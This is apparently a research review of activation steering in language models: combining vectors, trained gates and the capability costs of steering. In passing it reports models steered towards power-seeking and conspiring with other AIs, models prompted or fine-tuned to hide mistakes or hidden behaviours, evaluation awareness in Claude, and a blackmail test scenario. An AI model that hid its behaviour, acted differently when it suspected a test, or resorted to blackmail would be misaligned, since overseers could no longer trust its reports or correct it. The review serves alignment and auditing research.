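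Trait expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, and applying the vectors at separate layers produced incoherent text in both models. Trait expression fell further when up to four vectors were combined on realistic tasks (summaries and emails), and with four vectors, most methods produced none.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering at separate layers amplifies both traits at once, while merging the vectors at one layer lets the traits balance. A simpler explanation may be the difference in steering strength. They had tuned each vector alone to the strongest setting that kept average coherence at 75 or above, which left little room to add a second vector at full strength. The equal-length means shifted activations by only about the length of an average steering vector, whereas the tuned coefficients could make the shift about five times as large. Gentler steering probably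 explains some of the means' advantage in coherence. On Qwen, though, the layer-20 mean also expressed the traits better than steering at separate layers did, so the stronger steering did not improve trait expression there.

The table also includes a comparison at close to equal doses. When both traits had the same best layer, the sum used both vectors there at full strength, after removing the part of one that overlapped with the other. The separate-layers method used the same two coefficients but moved one vector down one layer. It did slightly better than the sum on Qwen and worse on Llama. This test is weak because the two methods were identical whenever the traits had different best layers, which pulls their averages together. But there is no sign in these results that moving a vector by one layer helps, and neighbouring vectors in the 2024 experiment were also only one layer apart.

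This helps explain the contrast with Kang and colleagues. They combined a language with a behaviour, two very different properties, at layers far apart. Subbiah and colleagues combined styles that conflict because they all affect the same word choices, and could choose only between layers 16 and 20.

### Four risky traits at once

Wicaksana and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2024 comparison. They steered models on four traits related to AI risk: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, willingness to accept harmful changes to their own goals, and willingness to conspire with other AIs. They compared adding an averaged vector at one layer, adding vectors at separate fixed layers, and their own method, SYNC, which chooses the layers for each token. They made some vectors by averaging activations and others by training.

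A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how steeply the score rose as they increased the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 0.1 means a difference of 0.3 points across the whole range. Averaged over the four traits, the slopes were:

| Model and type of vector | Merged | Fixed separate layers | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, averaged activations | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.225 |
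| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.022 | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| Mistral 7B, averaged activations | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.213 |

Merging the vectors nearly cancelled the steering. Putting them in separate layers clearly helped on Llama, but on Mistral it did worse on average than merging, and with trained vectors two of the four traits moved slightly in the wrong direction. The choice of layers may be the cause, since a layer that is good for detecting a trait is not necessarily good for steering it. Wicaksana and colleagues picked each trait's layer by how well it separated examples with the trait from examples without it, and on Mistral this put three of the four vectors in layers 0, 1 and 2.

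Even the Llama result does not show whether location matters, because averaging four vectors gives each a quarter of the dose it gets at its own layer. If the effect were proportional to dose, the merged vectors would have slopes of 0.024 and 0.036, a quarter of the separate-layer slopes. Their actual slopes were 0.016 and 0.022, so dilution alone could explain most of the gap between merged and separate-layer steering, with little of it due to interference. Steering effects are not really proportional to dose, so this is only a rough estimate.

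Results for a second group of traits (evil, hallucination and general sycophancy) support this reading. With trained vectors on Llama, merging the vectors worked almost as well as applying them at separate layers for hallucination (1.38 against 1.52) and equally well for sycophancy (0.73 for both). On Mistral, the merged vector increased hallucination, with a slope of 0.52, but using separate layers reversed the effect, with a slope of −0.46.

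SYNC's success is also partly due to merging. SYNC adds the average of all the vectors at every layer while the model reads the prompt, and assigns vectors to separate layers only once the model starts writing. When Wicaksana and colleagues tested the two parts on the four risky traits, the averaged vector in the prompt accounted for most of the improvement over fixed separate layers. An average that has almost no effect at one layer can evidently have a substantial effect when added at every layer.

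Steering at more layers can help one model and hurt another. *First-Order Steering* (2026) tests a different merging method, first at one layer and then at all layers. Using all layers raised average adherence to the target behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on a Mistral model. The best strengths and layers seem to depend on the model, the traits and the other vectors in use, so some researchers now train the strengths instead of setting them by hand. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), for example, uses jointly trained gates.

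## What does steering cost, and can trained methods make it usable for alignment?

An alignment method has to maintain many behaviours at once, in free text and on unfamiliar inputs, while leaving the model's other abilities nearly intact. Constant steering vectors fall well short of this. They often weaken one another, and most experiments tested them on questions much like those used to create them. Training the strength of each vector makes combinations work far better, but they still impair other abilities to some extent. Researchers who tested for this more widely found more damage than the 2024 results suggested.

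### Gates that set the strength

A constant coefficient pushes equally hard whether or not the text already shows the behaviour. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, the researchers replaced it with a gate, a small trained formula that computes the strength from the current activation. For two behaviours, the update at every layer is

h′ = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, where αᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

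Here dᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, an average difference as in CAA, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts only the gate's weights wᵢ and the number bᵢ, leaving the vectors and the model fixed.

In a made-up example with only the first behaviour, suppose d₁ = (1, 0), w₁ = (−0.5, 0) and b₁ = 2. An activation of (1, 2) gets a strength of 1.5 and moves to (2.5, 2). An activation of (4, 2) is already far enough along d₁, so its strength is 0. An activation of (6, 2) gets a strength of −1, so the gate moves it back to (5, 2).

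The researchers first trained each gate alone on 60 example answers, most written by a larger model. They then trained the gates for each combination together, with all the vectors active, so that each gate could adapt to the others. They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on the 126 pairings of nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formality, humour or truthfulness. The score is a harmonic mean of the separate ratings, so it drops sharply if any one rating is low.

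| Method | One language or behaviour | Language and behaviour together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Jointly trained gates | n/a | 82.5 |

About 15 of the 33 points between plain addition and joint gates come from using gates at all, and 18 from training them together. After joint training, the two gates more often had opposite signs, so that one added its vector while the other subtracted its own. The vectors were nearly at right angles, so simple cancellation cannot explain why plain addition did so badly. Strength may again be part of the explanation, because the constant coefficients came from tuning each vector alone, while joint training chose strengths for the combination.

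The gates' lead over prompting is less impressive than it looks, because it is clearest where the model resists the prompt. Two of the 14 behaviours were complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text, which safety-trained models mostly refuse to do when prompted. Without those two, prompting would beat the separately trained gates on single attributes, by 86.8 to 84.8. In pairs, if prompting scored close to zero on those two, it must have averaged about 84 on the other twelve, so those two behaviours may account for much of the joint gates' lead.

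On two Llama models, the researchers also measured accuracy on four tests of general knowledge and common sense. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates for two attributes and 41.6% with plain addition. Guessing would score about 31%, so plain addition removed roughly three quarters of the models' margin over chance, and joint gates removed about a sixth.

That is a large improvement, but the relative loss with joint gates is still nearly 10%, the level Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive. The loss also grew with the number of attributes, from 2.6 points for one gate to 6.8 for two and 9.5 for three, the most the researchers tested. If each further behaviour added about three points to the loss, steering ten would eliminate most of the margin over chance.

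### Other trained methods

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trained the vectors as well as the gates. Their method, MAT-Steer, moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones. Training penalises vectors that overlap and gates that open on text that is already good.

On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on truthfulness questions from 49.9% to 61.9%, with gains of 9.5 points on toxicity and 8.6 on bias. It beat fine-tuning and four earlier steering methods on all three. Truthfulness accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the penalty for steering good text, but by only 2.3 without the penalty for overlapping vectors, so leaving good text alone seems to matter more than keeping the vectors at right angles. However, the researchers who trained the joint gates could not get MAT-Steer to work well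 in their tests, where the second behaviour often barely changed.

K-Steering calculates its steering direction from the model's current activation instead of using stored vectors. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trained one small neural network to recognise all the behaviours from a model's activations. As the model runs, they calculate which change to the current activation would most increase the network's scores for the wanted behaviours, and move the activation that way.

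When K-Steering targeted one debating style in Llama 3.2 3B, a similar network's estimate that the style was present rose by 0.56. The increase was 0.25 with two styles and 0.09 with three, where plain CAA's was 0.08. A language model that read the text agreed with the network about which method was better in only 10 of 15 comparisons, and with three behaviours it rated CAA higher in three of five. Scores on a small sample of MMLU did not change, which may mean that the method is harmless or that the steering was too weak to change many answers. In the study of joint gates, K-Steering scored 43.2 on pairs, below plain addition.

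A third approach intervenes on the input rather than the layers. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained an artificial token for each behaviour, so that adding the token to a prompt has the same effect as a written instruction. They then trained an "and" token on pairs of behaviours. This token also worked for pairs not seen in training, for behaviours left out of its training, and for three behaviours at once. The steering tokens were better than written instructions or activation steering at making a model follow combinations of checkable constraints, such as length, format and language, and using tokens and instructions together worked better still.

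The "and" token addresses a weakness of joint gates, which need a separate training run for every combination of behaviours. Twenty behaviours make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A developer who always wants the same set needs only one run, but has to repeat it after adding a behaviour or changing the model. Steering tokens are trained to imitate a model that has received an instruction, which limits their use for alignment because they are unlikely to help much with a behaviour that instructions cannot produce.

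Training also makes steering take more compute, since all these methods add an optimisation step, and several need example answers for each behaviour. The joint gates were trained on answers that one model wrote and another accepted, so they can pick up the mistakes of both. If the second model accepts a false answer as honest, the gates learn to make such answers more likely. RLHF has a similar incentive problem, but it is milder here because the fixed vectors restrict what a gate can change.

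### Steering within a capability budget

Steering with even one vector at a time can damage a model more than a quick check reveals. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this for CAA using the seven behaviours from the original CAA work. The tests covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the Llama 2 7B Chat used in the 2024 experiments.

Raj set a capability budget, the largest loss of accuracy that steering may cause. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour based only on its effect on that behaviour, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). A coefficient passed only if, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, the change stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks.

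Suppose a coefficient of 0.5 strengthens a behaviour by 4 points with a worst-case loss of 0.8 points, and a coefficient of 1 strengthens it by 9 points with a worst-case loss of 2.4. A 1-point budget allows only the weaker setting. A 3-point budget allows both, so the procedure picks the stronger. Raj then fixed each choice and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and the loss on each of the three benchmarks stayed within the budget. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases per budget.

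| Budget | Cases where any steering was allowed | Survived on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, most failures were on the capability benchmarks, and 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behaviour as intended. Across all the chosen settings, the average effect was almost the same on new questions as on the old ones (0.124 against 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

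Steering is probably less damaging than the 37.5% figure suggests. If steering corrects 3% of 1,500 answers and makes another 3% wrong, the net loss is zero, but the pessimistic estimate is still a loss of more than a point. The procedure also picks the most effective setting that passes, which tends to lie near the limit and can easily fail on a new sample. Raj acknowledges that the cautious bounds may explain part of the low survival at 1 point. The 3-point result, where more than a quarter of the settings failed, is more informative.

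### Damage outside the guarded tests

A budget limits damage only to the abilities it covers. Using the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, Raj also tested GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 drops were statistically significant on their own, so the average is better evidence than any single result. The models also became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rising by 6.6%. Stronger steering did more damage.

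This makes the small drop in the 2024 paper, a couple of percentage points of top-1 accuracy, less reassuring. Van der Weij and colleagues measured accuracy on single tokens, and small errors add up over a long answer. A model that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time solves about 82% of the problems. If steering lowers the accuracy of each step to 97%, it solves about 74%. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a loss of one or two points per token could accompany much greater damage to reasoning.

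*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for traits that seem unrelated to safety can weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards.

Side effects on other behaviours are also hard to predict from the vectors. Raj made 1,176 measurements of one behaviour while steering another, and compared the effects with the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The rank correlation was 0.29, but only 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs, so similarity weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would rise or fall and barely predicted by how much. A developer who combines vectors therefore has to test the combination, whatever the vectors' cosine similarity.

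### Does control carry over to free text?

Raj's main measurements, like those of van der Weij and colleagues, used two-option questions. To see whether the effects carried over to open-ended answers, Raj had the models answer 24 open prompts per behaviour. Another model then rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
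|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended to steering in both directions. Steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more, possibly because any push away from their normal activations made them less accurate. Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to stop writing, and Raj left those cases out of the ratings. The sample is small and nobody checked the ratings against human judgement, but a matching score on two-option questions is weak evidence about what a model will write.

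Results are better for honesty in larger models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B under a system prompt telling them to hide their mistakes. They compared adding a constant vector with two selective methods, which act only on tokens whose activations lie on the dishonest side of a threshold. One of them moves these tokens to a value typical of honest text. If the threshold is 2 and the typical honest value is 5, a token at 1 moves to 5 and a token at 3 stays at 3.

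All three methods restored much of the lost honesty, and the effect lasted through five-turn conversations. Constant steering made the models repeat themselves more and lowered their scores on all three capability tests, including MMLU. The selective methods did less damage, though one still degraded Llama because many ordinary tokens fell below the honesty threshold.

The honesty vector also worked in settings it was not made for. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, the two selective methods raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, respectively. In a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data, they raised it from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%. The vector came from the original model, so a developer might be able to make a vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on later versions.

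Herbster and colleagues steered impostors towards honesty in Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players. This raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with one method and to 80% with the other. Win rates alone do not show that the impostors became more honest, because impostors that play badly also lose. The researchers also steered only one trait at a time, so their results do not show that steering towards honesty would still work when combined with several other vectors.

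### Steering as a tool for testing models

Anthropic's published uses of steering are mostly in testing. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, its researchers found before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 that the model had become more aware of being evaluated as training went on. Internal features related to evaluations had also become more active, and the researchers steered the model along those features to investigate. Anthropic again experimented with interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

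A later assessment, of Claude Mythos Preview, steered the model with vectors for emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and vectors for negative ones made them rarer. Few people would have guessed this from the vectors' names, which is a reason to test what a vector does rather than rely on its label.

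Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes research closer to a safeguard in actual use. The researchers found a direction in several open-weight models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its trained role as a helpful assistant, and they monitored activity along it. *Large Language Models Can Drift From Helpful Personas to Harmful Ones* reports that they also developed a way to correct a model that drifts from that role. This work was an experiment and does not describe how Anthropic runs its products.

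Steering is easier to use in testing than in deployment. An auditor can accept clumsy text or poor mathematics from a steered model, as long as the output reveals something the auditor can then check on the unsteered model. Herbster and colleagues tried this on AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An investigating AI agent that used selective honesty steering found the hidden behaviour about 80 to 90% of the time on the models they tested, compared with about 40% for the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark.

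Steering results are less trustworthy when they measure a change in how often a model misbehaves. According to gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the steering test from the Opus 4.6 system card on a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. Control vectors, which were not meant to represent awareness of testing, changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors that were. Random vectors did almost nothing in Raj's test, but Raj steered at one layer and measured two-option answers, while the institute's team steered at every layer in an open-ended scenario. If control vectors have the same effect, an increase in blackmail under steering is not good evidence that the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test. An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour through steering can still confirm it with the steering switched off.
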